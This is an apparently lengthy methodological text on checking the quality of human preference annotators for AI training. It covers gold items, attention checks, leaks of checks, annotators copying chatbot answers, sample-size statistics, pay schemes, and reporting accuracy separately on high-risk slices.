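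The best level of clarity depends on how inattentive annotators fail. The paper offers two models, each with an effort level θ between 0 and 1. One is the coin-toss model, with θ as the share of comparisons that the annotator judges properly. In the other, she notices only part of the difference between the responses, so her chance of choosing A is:

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−θ(score of A − score of B))

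For an annotator at half effort (θ = 0.5), the models give very different results on the clearest items:

| Chance that a fully attentive annotator is right | At half effort, if she guesses | At half effort, if she skims |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 60% | 55% | 55% |
| 90% | 70% | 75% |
| 99% | 74.5% | 91% |
| 99.99% | 75% | 99% |

Someone who guesses will often fail an extremely clear item, but someone who skims will get it right 99% of the time because its fault is so obvious. An item that attentive annotators get right 90% of the time would expose skimming more readily. The checks in the Prolific experiment were extremely clear items, for which a reward model gave the correct answer a probability above 99.99%. That probability doesn't measure how clear an item is to a person, and some participants missed these checks, but the project still shouldn't take all its attention checks from the very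 top of the ranking.

### What clear and hard items measure

Large-scale evidence on difficulty comes from an older study of a different kind of work. Abraham, Alonso and colleagues (2014), in *How Many Workers to Ask?*, analyzed 250,000 answers from 3,000 workers on Microsoft's internal crowdsourcing platform. The 2,700 questions came from 20 tasks, and each had at least 50 answers. The researchers sorted the workers into nine equal groups by error rate, and the questions into nine equal groups by difficulty. They then measured how many more errors each group made than the best workers did:

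| Questions | Extra errors, middle group of workers | Extra errors, worst group of workers |
|---|---:|---:|
| Easiest ninth | 1 point | 4 points |
| Middle ninth | 12 points | 36 points |
| Hardest ninth | 29 points | 50 points |

The worst workers would make about one more mistake than the best on 20 of the easiest questions, but ten more on 20 of the hardest. A developer who used only easy gold items would see little difference between most of these workers.

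The study probably overstates the contrast. Abraham and colleagues treated the majority answer as correct, so an expert who disagreed with a mistaken majority on a hard question counted as wrong. They also ranked workers by the same answers they then compared, which exaggerates the gaps between groups. The workers were answering multiple-choice questions for purposes such as evaluating a search engine, not judging preferences. But the gap grew so steadily with difficulty that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

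A hard item is useful only if its answer is settled, which rules out the choice between the two birthday poems. The flu-powder comparison qualifies, even though a reward model or a hurried annotator might get it wrong.

Clear items therefore mainly show effort, while hard items with settled answers mainly show skill. Suppose an attentive annotator gets 98% of clear items right, and someone with medical knowledge gets 90% of hard medical items right. An attentive annotator without that knowledge gets half of them right, and a careless one guesses on a fifth of all items:

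| Annotator | Clear items | Hard medical items |
|---|---:|---:|
| Attentive, knows the subject | 98% | 90% |
| Careless, knows the subject | 88% | 82% |
| Attentive, doesn't know the subject | 98% | 50% |
| Careless, doesn't know the subject | 88% | 50% |

The developer needs both scores because carelessness lowers the hard score too. An annotator with 82% on the hard items might be a careless expert or an attentive person with slightly less knowledge. If she also scores 88% on clear items, the coin-toss model puts her effort at 0.8, and the developer can estimate her accuracy when she pays attention:

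accuracy when attentive = (hard score − (1 − θ) / 2) / θ = (0.82 − 0.10) / 0.8 = 90%

The formula assumes she is equally careless on both kinds of item and has answered enough of each for the scores to be reliable. If her attention drifts mainly on long medical answers, it will underestimate her knowledge. The result is only a rough guide to what the developer should ask her about.

Averaging both kinds of item into one score could give the careless expert the same result as an attentive annotator without medical knowledge. But the expert may need shorter shifts or a warning, while the other annotator only needs to stop judging medical comparisons.

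### When annotators recognize the checks

Hidden gold items work only while annotators can't tell them apart from the other items. Checco, Bates and Demartini (2018), in *All That Glitters Is Gold*, showed that a group of workers could often identify the gold items by pooling what they had seen. A gold set is much smaller than the job it monitors, so its items keep reappearing.

An extended version, *Adversarial Attacks on Crowdsourcing Quality Control* (2020), simulated the consequences using records from a real job with 230 workers. By sharing information, the workers could cut their time by about half while keeping their average accuracy above the job's 70% cutoff. The simulation assumed that every worker took part and tried to save as much time as possible. If only a tenth took part, the savings would be negligible.

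Checco and colleagues also studied how workers behave when they know which questions are gold. They recruited 244 people to classify problems mentioned in product reviews, and some saw a label identifying each gold question before they answered it. These workers spent longer on the labeled questions, but their accuracy on the others didn't fall, so workers who recognize a check don't necessarily neglect the other questions. After the first three pages, their accuracy on the unlabeled questions was 92%, compared with 64% in the group without labels. The researchers suggest that knowing where the checks were may have reduced stress. But the workers knew that the people running the task had supplied the labels, so they may have behaved better than workers trying to avoid detection would.

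The invented project's hidden checks are unusually easy to spot because each ordinary comparison gets only one label. If each annotator sees 49 of the 490 random items, each item reaches four annotators on average. Two annotators who remember judging the same comparison can therefore be sure it was a hidden check. The developer could send 500 ordinary comparisons to four annotators each as decoys. This would require 1,500 extra labels, but a comparison that two annotators both remember would then be about as likely to be a decoy as a check. The developer could also use the extra labels to measure how often annotators agree.

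Rotating the same small pool of checks does little good. Checco and colleagues simulated a system that always showed the least-used gold question next, and found no significant difference in what workers could gain. A larger pool helps more, but in one of their examples, raising the share of gold questions from 4.4% to 12.4% would add 54% to the cost of the crowd's work. Keeping the same workers for longer also helps, because a few long-serving workers together see fewer repeated checks than many newcomers would.

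The project therefore retires items after a set number of uses and adds new ones. It replaces the random items with others drawn at random from the same slice, which keeps the accuracy estimate sound. New items also help detect leaks. If annotators get 95% of the old everyday items right but only 85% of the new ones, they may be recognizing the old items. Before concluding this, the developer should check that the new items aren't harder or badly labeled.

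Abraham and colleagues propose a cheaper way to produce gold items. The developer starts with a small set that experts have labeled, uses it to find reliable workers, and has those workers label more. It collects one answer at a time and stops when the leading answer is far enough ahead:

|votes for A − votes for B| ≥ C√t − εt

Here t is the number of answers so far, and C and ε control how cautious the rule is. With C = 2 and ε = 0.2, three matching answers are enough. If one of the first three differs from the other two, the developer needs at least six answers, split five to one. On a dataset of 800 language questions, a rule of this kind needed about six answers per question to roughly match the accuracy of a simple majority of ten.

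This method would suit the project's clear items, which most careful annotators can answer correctly. It would be risky for items that mislead most people, such as the flu-powder comparison, so new hard items still need specialists.

Visible gold leaks faster than hidden checks because annotators learn which items were tests and what the answers were. But it can improve the work directly instead of only detecting failures. The project uses visible gold in short refresher sessions, with expendable training items, and gives no immediate feedback on hidden checks.

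### When a chatbot supplies the answers

An annotator can also give each comparison to a chatbot and submit its choice as her own. The developer then pays for a human judgment but trains its assistant on another model's preferences. Annotators who use the same chatbot will share its mistakes, and measuring how often they agree can't catch those mistakes.

Clear gold items are poor at catching annotators who copy an AI's answers. Li and colleagues' two AI judges each matched more than 95% of the corrected labels on HaluEval, so an annotator who copied either one would have scored above 95% on those items. Choosing gold items by a reward model's certainty may make the problem worse, because items that are easy for one model are often easy for others. Asking annotators for written reasons doesn't help much either, since a chatbot can write those too.

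Hard items with settled answers are more promising if widely used chatbots get them wrong. The developer can run these items through several chatbots and record the wrong answers each one gives. Suppose a chatbot misses ten of the items, and attentive annotators miss each of them 30% of the time. If an annotator's mistakes were independent, she would miss nine or more of the ten about once in 7,000 times. The real chance is higher, because the same fluent error can mislead both people and chatbots. Missing that many is a reason to talk to her, but it doesn't prove that she copied the answers.

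The developer has to repeat this exercise whenever a new model appears, because the new model may get the same items right. The developer also shouldn't send gold items to any service that might store them or train on them.

Speed is even weaker evidence. Checco and colleagues warn that timing checks can fail honest workers who are faster than average, while someone trying to avoid detection can wait before submitting an answer. An annotator who uses a chatbot might also take longer than one who reads quickly.

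The guideline should also specify what help annotators may use. Looking up the maximum dose of paracetamol in a reference work is good practice, and an annotator could reasonably think that asking a chatbot is just as acceptable. In the project, annotators may consult named references for facts but may not ask an AI system which response is better. If an annotator breaks a rule that was never written down, the project should explain the rule to her before considering a penalty.

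### Pay, scoring and appeals

Screening requires work from people who may never get the job. If 100 candidates apply for the project's 40 places and each spends two hours on an unpaid test, the 60 who are rejected will get nothing for 120 hours of work. In OpenAI's survey of its annotators, most said they were fairly paid, but only 19 people responded, and all of them had already been hired. The project pays every candidate who completes the screening, whatever the result. It also keeps unlabeled comparisons out of the test so that it doesn't use applications to get annotation work done.

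Hidden checks also take up paid working time. Checco and colleagues say workers should be paid for gold questions even though the answers add nothing new to the dataset. They also argue that crowdsourcing systems give the client full control over quality decisions, while the workers, who often have insecure jobs, bear the responsibility for failure. They propose basing quality control on trust instead of constant monitoring. A developer still needs some evidence about the quality of its labels, especially for medical advice, but it can collect that evidence without keeping the rules secret.

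Annotators can know that hidden checks exist, what standard they have to meet and what happens if they miss it, without knowing which items are checks. The participants in the Prolific experiment knew that their bonus depended on an attention check that looked like the other comparisons. If a bonus requires correct answers on two check items, a careful annotator who gets each item right 95% of the time would still lose it about one time in ten. If she sees only the result, she can't tell whether she was careless, was unlucky, or gave the right answer and the gold label was wrong.

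Kocoń and colleagues used a less automatic approach during live work. Senior reviewers spot-checked ratings for unusual scores, inconsistent use of the criteria and signs of fatigue. When ratings seemed unjustified, they gave feedback or asked the annotator to explain. When an annotator skipped an unusually large number of samples, they checked the samples' difficulty and the annotator's workload. This takes more staff time than an automatic cutoff, but it can reveal that the problem is the assignment rather than the annotator.

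The same project sent harmful and controversial prompts only to specially trained annotators. The invented project should apply that rule to its checks too. An annotator who has asked not to see self-harm content shouldn't receive it just to fill a gap in her test scores.

The strongest reason for appeals is that even adjudicated gold labels are sometimes wrong, as Moll and colleagues found. An annotator with good reasons for a "wrong" answer may have found an error that two reviewers and an adjudicator missed. If the developer dismisses her automatically, it loses a good annotator and the evidence that its label needs correcting.

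When an annotator falls below the standard, the project warns her and shows her several of the items she missed, with the recorded rationales. She can contest any of these items, and each contested item gets the same blind review as any other suspect gold item. If she was right, the developer corrects her score and the scores of everyone who gave the same answer. The developer pays her for completed work whether or not she was right, and stops assigning her high-risk comparisons while a serious appeal is open.

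Each appeal reveals a gold item, so the developer has to retire it. Thirty contested items would use up less than 6% of the project's 530 hidden gold items. An annotator could in theory appeal repeatedly to collect answers for her colleagues, so the project limits how many items it shows at once.

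## How many gold items an annotator must answer

An annotator who gets 45 of 50 gold items right scores 90%, but on so short a test her true accuracy could easily be several points higher or lower. A Wilson interval gives the range of true accuracies that fit a score reasonably well. For a score of s on n items, its limits are:

(s + z²/2n ± z√(s(1 − s)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Setting z to 1.96 gives a 95% interval, which for 45 out of 50 runs from about 79% to 96%. If the developer requires at least 85% accuracy, this score doesn't show whether the annotator meets the requirement. The more familiar method, the score plus or minus a margin of error, is unreliable on short tests. For an annotator who gets ten out of ten, it gives a margin of zero, even though ten right answers don't prove that she never makes a mistake. The Wilson interval for the same score is 72% to 100%.

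Quadrupling the number of items only halves the width of the interval, which still runs from 85% to 93% for an annotator who answers 180 of 200 correctly. How long a test should be depends on how small a difference the developer needs to detect.

### Effort and clarity

Liu and colleagues work this out for carelessness, using the coin-toss model. The annotator attends to a share η of her comparisons and guesses the rest. On a given comparison, she would choose A with probability p if she were paying attention, and the expert who checks her would choose A with probability q. When she attends, they agree if both choose A or both choose B:

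pq + (1 − p)(1 − q) = ½ + 2(p − ½)(q − ½)

When she guesses, they agree half the time. Weighting the two cases by η and 1 − η gives:

P(agree) = (1 + cη) / 2, where c = 4(p − ½)(q − ½)

The average of c over the items measures how clear they are to both the annotator and the expert. It is 1 if both would always choose the same response and 0 if either is equally likely to choose each response. If each would choose A 90% of the time, c is 0.64 and a fully attentive annotator agrees with the expert on 82% of items. If the two tend to prefer different responses, c is negative and the annotator's score falls as she pays more attention.

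When the gold label is settled, the formula no longer includes the expert's uncertainty. If that label is A, q is 1 and c is 2p − 1. An item that attentive annotators get right 95% of the time therefore has a c of 0.9, and one they get right 65% of the time has a c of 0.3.

Suppose the developer wants to tell a fully attentive annotator (η = 1) from one who guesses on a fifth of her comparisons (η = 0.8). The developer will let the careless annotator pass 5% of the time and wants the attentive one to pass at least 80% of the time. If their expected scores are p₁ and p₀, the number of items required is about:

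n = [(1.645√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.842√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

| Clarity, c | Attentive annotator's score | Careless annotator's score | Items needed |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.9 | 95% | 86% | 71 |
| 0.7 | 85% | 78% | 197 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 70% | about 500 |
| 0.3 | 65% | 62% | about 1,600 |

The gap between the two annotators' scores is nine points on the clearest items but only three on the least clear, and that difference alone means nine times as many items are needed to tell them apart. Scores near 65% also vary more by chance than scores near 95%, which raises the number further. A test made of the least clear items would have to be longer than the annotator's whole job in the invented project, which is 1,250 comparisons.

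On the 71-item test, with a pass mark of 66, the careless annotator still passes about 6% of the time and the fully attentive one fails about 14% of the time. If all forty annotators were fully attentive, five or six would still fail. A developer who would rather protect careful annotators can reverse the error rates, so that 5% of careful annotators and 80% of careless ones fail. This takes about 53 items of the same clarity.

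The developer also has to know c, because a score measures only the product cη. If the developer assumes a c of 0.9 but the true value is 0.7, a fully attentive annotator will score 85% and appear to be guessing on more than a fifth of her work. Before judging anyone on the items, the developer should have a few trusted annotators answer them with plenty of time, to find the score that full attention produces.

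### Inspecting ordinary work

A developer can choose clear gold items, but an expert who inspects a random sample of an annotator's ordinary labels has to judge whatever comparisons are drawn, clear or not. Liu and colleagues proved that in any such inspection, the chance that a careless annotator passes plus the chance that a careful one fails is at least ½e^(−nD). Here n is the number of comparisons inspected, and D (the Kullback–Leibler divergence) measures how much the two annotators' answer distributions differ on a typical comparison.

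For example, if on each comparison 75% of attentive people would choose the same response, D is about 0.0064 for the two annotators above. Any test then needs at least about 250 comparisons to bring the combined error below 10%. If 95% would agree, the minimum falls to about 28.

The researchers calculated this limit for four real datasets. On three of them (PKU, HelpSteer and Ultra), inspecting 100 to 500 samples brought the combined error down to a level they considered reasonable. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because most of its comparisons have a clear winner.

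These figures are a best case, because they assume an inspector who knows exactly what share of people would prefer each response, which no human expert does. They also assume that the annotator is equally attentive on every kind of comparison and that, when she guesses, she is equally likely to pick either response. The shares came from the datasets or from preference models, so a model that exaggerates how divided people are would make the estimate too high.

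Liu and colleagues conclude that expert inspection is impractical. If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and an expert has to check several hundred of them, the developer might as well hire the expert to do the labeling, but would still need someone to check the expert's labels. This is a good argument against inspecting each annotator's work separately, but a weaker one against a gold set, because reviewers decide each item's correct answer once and many annotators can then answer it.

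### Self-consistency checks

Liu and colleagues' own proposal is the self-consistency check, in which an annotator judges the same comparison twice without being told. A guess matches the earlier answer half the time. An attentive annotator's two answers match with probability 1 − δ/2, where δ allows for the fact that people sometimes change their minds. Together:

P(same answer twice) = ½ + η(1 − δ)/2

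This has the same form as the earlier formula, with 1 − δ in place of c. The advantage is that δ depends on how stable one person's preferences are, not on how much people differ. An annotator who loves rhymed poems will choose the rhymed birthday poem both times, although half her colleagues would choose the other. Liu and colleagues set δ at 0.02 in their calculations about pay. At that value, 37 repeated comparisons would replace the 71 gold items, and nobody would have to decide which labels are correct.

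The assumption that δ is small is the weak point. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of how people want chatbots to use remembered information about a user, had ten participants rejudge the same response pairs after three days. They preferred the same response in only 68% of 75 comparisons. If all ten were fully attentive both times, δ was 0.64, and a test built on such comparisons would need more than 1,000 repeats.

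That calculation is rough because the participants could also answer "about the same", which the formula doesn't allow for, and because 75 judgments from ten people leave a wide margin of error. The pairs may also have been unusually close. Slight preferences were much less consistent than strong ones, and the researchers used only the strong ones to test models. A developer should therefore repeat comparisons that have a fairly clear winner, although this gives up some of the method's advantage on divisive ones. The match rate also can't distinguish inattention from unstable preferences, since someone with perfectly stable preferences who paid attention to 36% of the comparisons would also be expected to match 68% of the time.

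The more serious limitation is that repeats can't expose an annotator who is consistently wrong, whether she reads "helpful" as "kind", doesn't know the four-hour rule or saves effort by always choosing the longer response. Swapping the order of the responses the second time catches an annotator who always clicks on the left, because her two choices will never match, but it doesn't catch these other errors.

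Repeats and gold items are therefore more useful together. An annotator who answers repeats inconsistently and also misses gold items is probably careless, while one who answers repeats consistently but misses gold items has more likely misread the guideline or lacks some knowledge. The repeats should be days apart, so that she judges the comparison again instead of remembering her answer.

### Estimating reliability without gold

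When several annotators judge the same comparisons, a developer can also estimate their reliability from the pattern of agreement. Dawid and Skene published the standard method in 1979, and Ipeirotis (2011) summarized it in a talk on crowdsourcing. The developer first treats the majority answer to each item as correct and calculates how often each annotator departs from it. The developer then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to annotators with lower error rates, and repeats both steps using the new answers until the results stop changing.

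The method produces a confusion matrix for each worker, which shows how often the worker gives each answer for each true answer. The matrix can reveal problems that don't show up in a single accuracy figure. In Ipeirotis's example, workers classified websites as G or X, and one worker labeled 99.9% of the G sites correctly but also labeled 99.2% of the X sites as G. If 95% of the sites were G, that worker would have been about 95% accurate, which anyone could match by labeling every site G without looking at it.

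Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, applied the method to preference data. Their matrices have three rows and three columns, for A, B and a tie, and an annotator's reliability is the average of her three rates of correct answers. Reliability averaged 0.646 across the 227 annotators in MultiPref. The method also relabeled many comparisons as ties, raising the share of ties from 12% to 29%, and the researchers dropped these from training. In most of their tests, models trained on the resulting labels did better than models trained on simple combined votes.

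Better training results don't show that the reliability scores are right. The method assumes that each comparison has a true preference, although Huang and colleagues describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that one answer is objectively correct. Annotators who share a mistake will still look reliable because their answers agree, while someone with a minority taste will look unreliable. Jin, Carman and colleagues (2018) say in *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods* that combining answers this way requires most of the crowd to be reliable and each question to have enough answers.

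The flu-powder item fails the first condition. Two of the three pilot annotators chose the unsafe answer, so the method would probably have treated that answer as correct and marked down the annotator who was right.

The invented project fails the second condition, because nearly all its comparisons get one label. The 500 decoy comparisons would provide only about 50 shared labels per annotator. MultiPref had about 184 labels per annotator on average, and Huang and colleagues still found a group of annotators with implausibly low scores, mainly people who had labeled very few comparisons. Their other dataset, HelpSteer2, doesn't identify its annotators, so they treated each position in the list of ratings as if it were one person, and scores calculated that way can't support a decision about anyone's job.

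### The square-root rule

An older rule of thumb gives a direct answer to how many gold items to use. In *Scoring Workers in Crowdsourcing* (2013), Qiang Liu, Steyvers and Ihler studied workers who estimate quantities such as prices. Each worker answers ℓ questions, of which k are control questions with known answers. The developer uses the control questions to measure the worker's bias, subtracts it from her other estimates, and averages the corrected estimates of several workers. More control questions give a better correction but leave fewer answers to average, so the squared error is proportional to:

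(1 + 1/k) / (ℓ − k)

If workers differ only in their bias, the error is lowest when k is close to √ℓ. The best k is about √(2ℓ) if they differ only in how noisy they are, and about √(3ℓ) if they differ in both.

An annotator in the invented project judges 1,250 ordinary comparisons and 60 gold items, or 1,310 in all. The three versions of the rule give roughly 36, 51 and 63 gold items, so 60 looks about right, but the rule is not a strong reason to choose either 60 or 36, because the error in the simplest version differs by less than 1% between them.

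The rule is also meant to minimize the error in an average of several people's numerical estimates, whereas the project collects one choice per comparison and uses gold items to check whether each annotator is good enough. When the researchers tested the rule on household prices and American football scores, it worked well for football, but the best number of control questions for prices was somewhat higher than predicted.

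The researchers also tried a method that estimates workers' reliability from all their answers, including those to questions with unknown answers. In theory, it needs far fewer control questions. When they deliberately gave it a model that ignored workers' biases, it needed almost half of all questions to be controls and did worse than the simple method. A developer who relies on agreement between annotators to use fewer gold items runs the same risk whenever annotators share a bias that the statistical model omits.

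### When pay depends on the score

All these calculations assume that effort is fixed, but an annotator who is paid by results can adjust it. Suppose she earns a bonus for getting at least 55 of 60 gold items right. If she expects to get 59, trying harder barely improves her chance of the bonus, so she can relax until her expected score is just safely above the cutoff. A longer test makes her result depend less on luck, so she can aim even closer to the cutoff.

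Testing is harder when annotators respond to the bonus, because they gather near the pass mark and are almost alike. With annotators whose efforts are fixed at 80% and 100%, the gap stays the same however long the test is, so the chance of confusing them falls exponentially as the developer adds items.

Liu and colleagues measure how far the developer's payoff falls short of what it would be if effort were directly visible. Under a bonus with a single threshold, which they call a binary contract, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of monitored items. Under a linear contract, which pays in proportion to the share of items the annotator gets right, it shrinks in proportion to 1/n, which they prove is the best rate any contract can achieve. Going from 60 items to 240 would cut the shortfall to about 43% with a bonus and to 25% with linear pay. *Incentivizing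 High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* extends the result for bonuses to a wider class of tests.

The proofs assume that annotators dislike risk, can choose any level of effort, and find each further improvement at least as hard as the last. If annotators didn't mind risk, linear pay would work perfectly with any number of items. If they could choose only from a few fixed levels of effort, a bonus would do much better than it does here. The proofs give the rate at which the shortfall shrinks but not its size at 60 items, so they don't establish that linear pay is better for a project of this size.

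Still, linear pay is less risky for a careful annotator. Suppose she has a 95% chance of getting each item right. If a $300 bonus required at least 55 correct answers out of 60, she would miss it about 8% of the time. At $5 per correct answer, she would earn $285 on average, and her pay would rarely differ from that by more than $17.

It is less certain whether either scheme improves the labels. Hettiachchi and colleagues found that bonuses alone did not improve the boxes workers drew around faces, but bonuses and warnings together helped when added to visible gold. They cite earlier research in which pay raised quality on tasks where extra effort improves the result, though the most and least engaged workers hardly responded. Any payment tied to gold items also gives annotators a reason to identify those items, so the invented project pays a flat rate and uses gold scores for feedback and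 retraining.

### Sixty gold answers per annotator

Each annotator in the project answers 60 hidden gold items with settled labels: 30 everyday requests and 10 from each high-risk slice. A score of 90% means something different for each group:

| Gold items | Correct | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| All 60 | 54 | 80% to 95% |
| 30 everyday | 27 | 74% to 97% |
| 10 from one high-risk slice | 9 | 60% to 98% |

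The total score is the best guide to carelessness. If the items have a clarity of 0.9 and the pass mark is 56, an annotator who guesses on a fifth of her work passes 6% of the time, and a fully attentive one fails 18% of the time. With only the 30 everyday items and a pass mark of 28, each of these errors would happen 19% of the time. However, hard medical items have a clarity below 0.9, so a low total can also reflect missing knowledge. The total also isn't an estimate of her accuracy on ordinary work, because half the gold items are high-risk, compared with 5% of ordinary work.

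Ten items can be enough to detect a large gap in knowledge. If the pass mark is eight out of ten, an annotator who gets 90% of hard medical items right fails 7% of the time, and one who gets 50% right because she doesn't know the subject passes 5% of the time. The same test is nearly useless for detecting smaller differences, since an annotator who is right 80% of the time would pass about two times in three. Distinguishing an 80% annotator from a 90% one, at the error rates used earlier, would take about 83 items from that slice.

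If all forty annotators take the test in all three high-risk slices, about eight of the 120 results will be failures even if everyone is fully competent. The project therefore gives an annotator who fails a slice ten more items, and stops assigning her that kind of comparison only if she fails again. This reduces the expected number of mistaken exclusions from eight to fewer than one, but it also raises the chance that someone who is guessing will pass from 5% to 11%.

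The developer could get more from the same number of gold answers by giving each high-risk slice to fewer people. If the 500 self-harm comparisons are spread evenly, each annotator judges 12 or 13, hardly more than the 10 gold items used to check them. If eight trained annotators judged all 500, each would judge about 63, and the same total of 400 gold answers would allow 50 per person. Fewer people would also have to read distressing material. But one annotator's misunderstanding would then affect an eighth of the slice.

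The project puts half of an annotator's 60 gold items among her first 300 comparisons, so that if she has misread the guideline, there are fewer labels to redo. If the gold items were spread evenly through the work, she would have labeled 625 ordinary comparisons before she had answered 30 of them.

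## Reporting accuracy separately on high-risk slices

Two teams apply to label the invented project's next 50,000 comparisons, which have the same mix of topics as the first. The developer draws new gold items at random until each slice has 100 with settled labels, and each team answers every item once:

| Slice | Share of the work | Team A correct | Team B correct |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Everyday | 95% | 92% | 91% |
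| Medical advice | 3% | 80% | 88% |
| Self-harm | 1% | 60% | 85% |
| Dual-use | 1% | 55% | 84% |
| Weighted by frequency | | 91.0% | 90.8% |

A developer who looked only at the bottom row would hire Team A. At these rates, Team A would get 3,800 everyday comparisons wrong and Team B 4,275. In the high-risk slices, Team A would get 725 wrong and Team B 335. Team B is the better choice if a high-risk mistake is more than about 1.2 times as harmful as an everyday one, as a mistake about an overdose surely is.

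The one-point gap on everyday items could easily be chance. The 25-point gap on self-harm items is much too large to be chance, since its 95% interval runs from 13 to 37 points.

The developer could account for harm in the average by counting each high-risk mistake as, say, ten everyday ones. Team B would then win easily. But ten is a guess, and the developer still couldn't tell from a single score which labels to fix.

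### Failures that averages have hidden

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) evaluates a model that looks for collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. The model's overall AUC was 0.87, meaning it would score a random X-ray with the condition above a random one without it 87% of the time. The AUC was 0.94 for patients with a chest drain but only 0.77 for those without one.

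The model did worst on patients who had not received a drain, the usual treatment for a collapsed lung, and whose lives were therefore in the most danger. About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the average mostly reflected cases that a doctor had already found.

The researchers call unrecognized subsets like these hidden stratification. It can occur within a slice as well as across a whole dataset. In the project, annotators might do well on prompts that mention suicide and badly on prompts that only hint at it, and the self-harm score would average the two.

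Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried three ways to find such subsets, including labeling them in advance and reading through the model's mistakes. Labeling showed that a model which detected 98.1% of hip fractures detected only 90.0% of the subtle ones, but it can't reveal a subset that nobody thought to list. A radiologist noticed the missing drains by reading through the mistakes, but a rare subset may not produce enough mistakes for anyone to see the pattern.

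The third method is to have a program group similar cases and compare the groups' error rates. On the chest X-rays, 84% of the collapsed lungs in a low-error group had drains, compared with 17% in a high-error group. On X-rays of bones and joints, the same method found no useful division.

Later work has made automatic grouping more convincing. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (Bissoto, Hoang et al., 2025) compared it with slicing by recorded attributes such as age and sex. On chest X-rays, automatic grouping repeatedly found groups with less than 60% accuracy, although most groups were around 90%. Slicing by recorded attributes found none that weak. However, the discovered groups didn't match the recorded attributes well, so it is hard to say what the X-rays in a weak group had in common.

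Bissoto and colleagues divided more than 22,000 test X-rays into 15 groups. Dividing the project's 100 self-harm items the same way would leave only six or seven in each group, so reading the mistakes is more practical. Suppose reviewers read Team A's 40 self-harm mistakes and find that 28 involve indirect wording. Because the reviewers were looking for a pattern, the developer should test this one on new prompts with indirect wording before acting on it.

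An average can also hide bad gold labels. Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, studied whether a language model unfairly prefers its own news summaries. Their gold label for each pair was the majority vote of three other language models. When people checked 283 of these labels, they agreed with 80.2%, which the researchers considered good support for the labels as a whole. The agreement varied greatly by subset:

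| Subset | People agreed with the gold label |
|---|---:|
| Model and gold judges both preferred the other model's summary | 90.5% |
| Model and gold judges both preferred the model's own summary | 84.7% |
| Model preferred its own summary, gold judges preferred the other | 43.8% |
| All | 80.2% |

The study counts the third subset as bias, and on those pairs people agreed with the gold judges less often than chance. Barzdukas and colleagues report that they could reverse up to 97% of the biased choices by adjusting the model's internal activity. If people often disagreed with the gold judges on such pairs, some of those reversals may have made the choice worse.

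The 43.8% figure is imprecise because it covers only part of the 283 labels. Some drop was also likely, because the subset contains only cases where the model disagreed with the gold label, and wrong gold labels tend to be more common in such cases. Still, the study's main conclusion depends on this subset, so 80.2% is the wrong figure for judging whether its labels are good enough.

### Agreement by category in recent datasets

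Several recent projects publish annotator agreement by category, but the categories are more often subjects than risks. *HelpSteer3-Preference* reports weighted kappas of 0.896 for general requests, 0.894 for science and mathematics, 0.897 for code and 0.857 for languages other than English. These figures are high and similar partly because the researchers kept only the three annotations that agreed most on each comparison, then dropped comparisons that still had large disagreements. They had also filtered out potentially unsafe prompts, so the dataset can't show how well annotators handle prompts about self-harm.

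*DualEval* (2026) compares reward models with human choices and gives the number of pairs in each category. Its better reward model picked the response people preferred in 87.5% of 120 mathematics pairs but 73.9% of 195 coding pairs. It has no separate safety category. *LegalRewardBench* (2026) reports human agreement of about 80%, based on a second check of about 67 of its 1,331 pairs (5%). If those 67 pairs were spread evenly over the benchmark's five levels of legal skill, each level would have about 13, and one judgment would change that level's agreement rate by nearly eight points.

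Safety and medical evaluations come closer to what the project needs. *IndicSafe* (2026), a safety benchmark for South Asian languages, compares an AI judge with human annotators. Kappa was 0.71 on harmful instructions but 0.56 on tricky or ambiguous prompts. In *Beyond Acuity Accuracy* (2026), two clinicians rated AI tools for emergency triage on a six-point scale. They gave identical scores 48.7% of the time overall and 90% of the time on medical jargon, but only 37.5% on the safety of the advice. Their safety scores were within one point 87.5% of the time, so most disagreements about safety were small.

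The strongest evidence against slicing by topic comes from HealthBench, a medical benchmark in which physicians judge whether AI responses meet written criteria. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5% of cases. The rate ranged only from 19.2% to 30.0% across seven types of case, with emergency referrals at 25.8%. Differences between physicians and between criteria explained less than a fifth of the variation in their labels, and HealthBench's own categories did not reduce the unexplained variation.

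Topic is therefore a poor guide to which individual comparisons will cause trouble. But the project chooses its high-risk slices because errors there do more harm, not because errors are more common there. The developer needs to know the error rate on these slices even if it is ordinary.

### The report for each slice

The developer should fix the slices, minimum standards and statistical tests before seeing any results. Otherwise, someone who wants to hire Team A could merge the three high-risk slices or remove the hardest self-harm items as "ambiguous". *AcuityBench* (2026), a benchmark on how urgently patients need care, shows how much such choices can affect a result. It divided 667 cases by how much physicians disagreed about them, which almost guaranteed a large gap in agreement between the two parts. Chance-corrected agreement was 0.863 on one part and 0.041 on the other. This is a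 reasonable way to separate clear cases from ambiguous ones, but 0.863 would be a misleading estimate of overall agreement among physicians.

Each row of the report gives the number of correct answers, the number of items and the 95% Wilson interval. The project requires at least 80% accuracy in every slice. A team passes if its whole interval is above 80%, fails if the whole interval is below it, and otherwise gets a result of "undecided":

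| Slice | Team A | 95% interval | Result | Team B | 95% interval | Result |
|---|---:|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| Everyday | 92/100 | 85% to 96% | Pass | 91/100 | 84% to 95% | Pass |
| Medical advice | 80/100 | 71% to 87% | Undecided | 88/100 | 80.2% to 93% | Pass |
| Self-harm | 60/100 | 50% to 69% | Fail | 85/100 | 77% to 91% | Undecided |
| Dual-use | 55/100 | 45% to 64% | Fail | 84/100 | 76% to 90% | Undecided |

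Team B doesn't fail on any slice, but it hasn't yet shown that it meets the standard on self-harm or dual-use requests. Under a simpler rule that compared each score with 80%, Team B would have passed on every slice. Team A would also have passed on medical advice, where its true accuracy could be as low as 71%.

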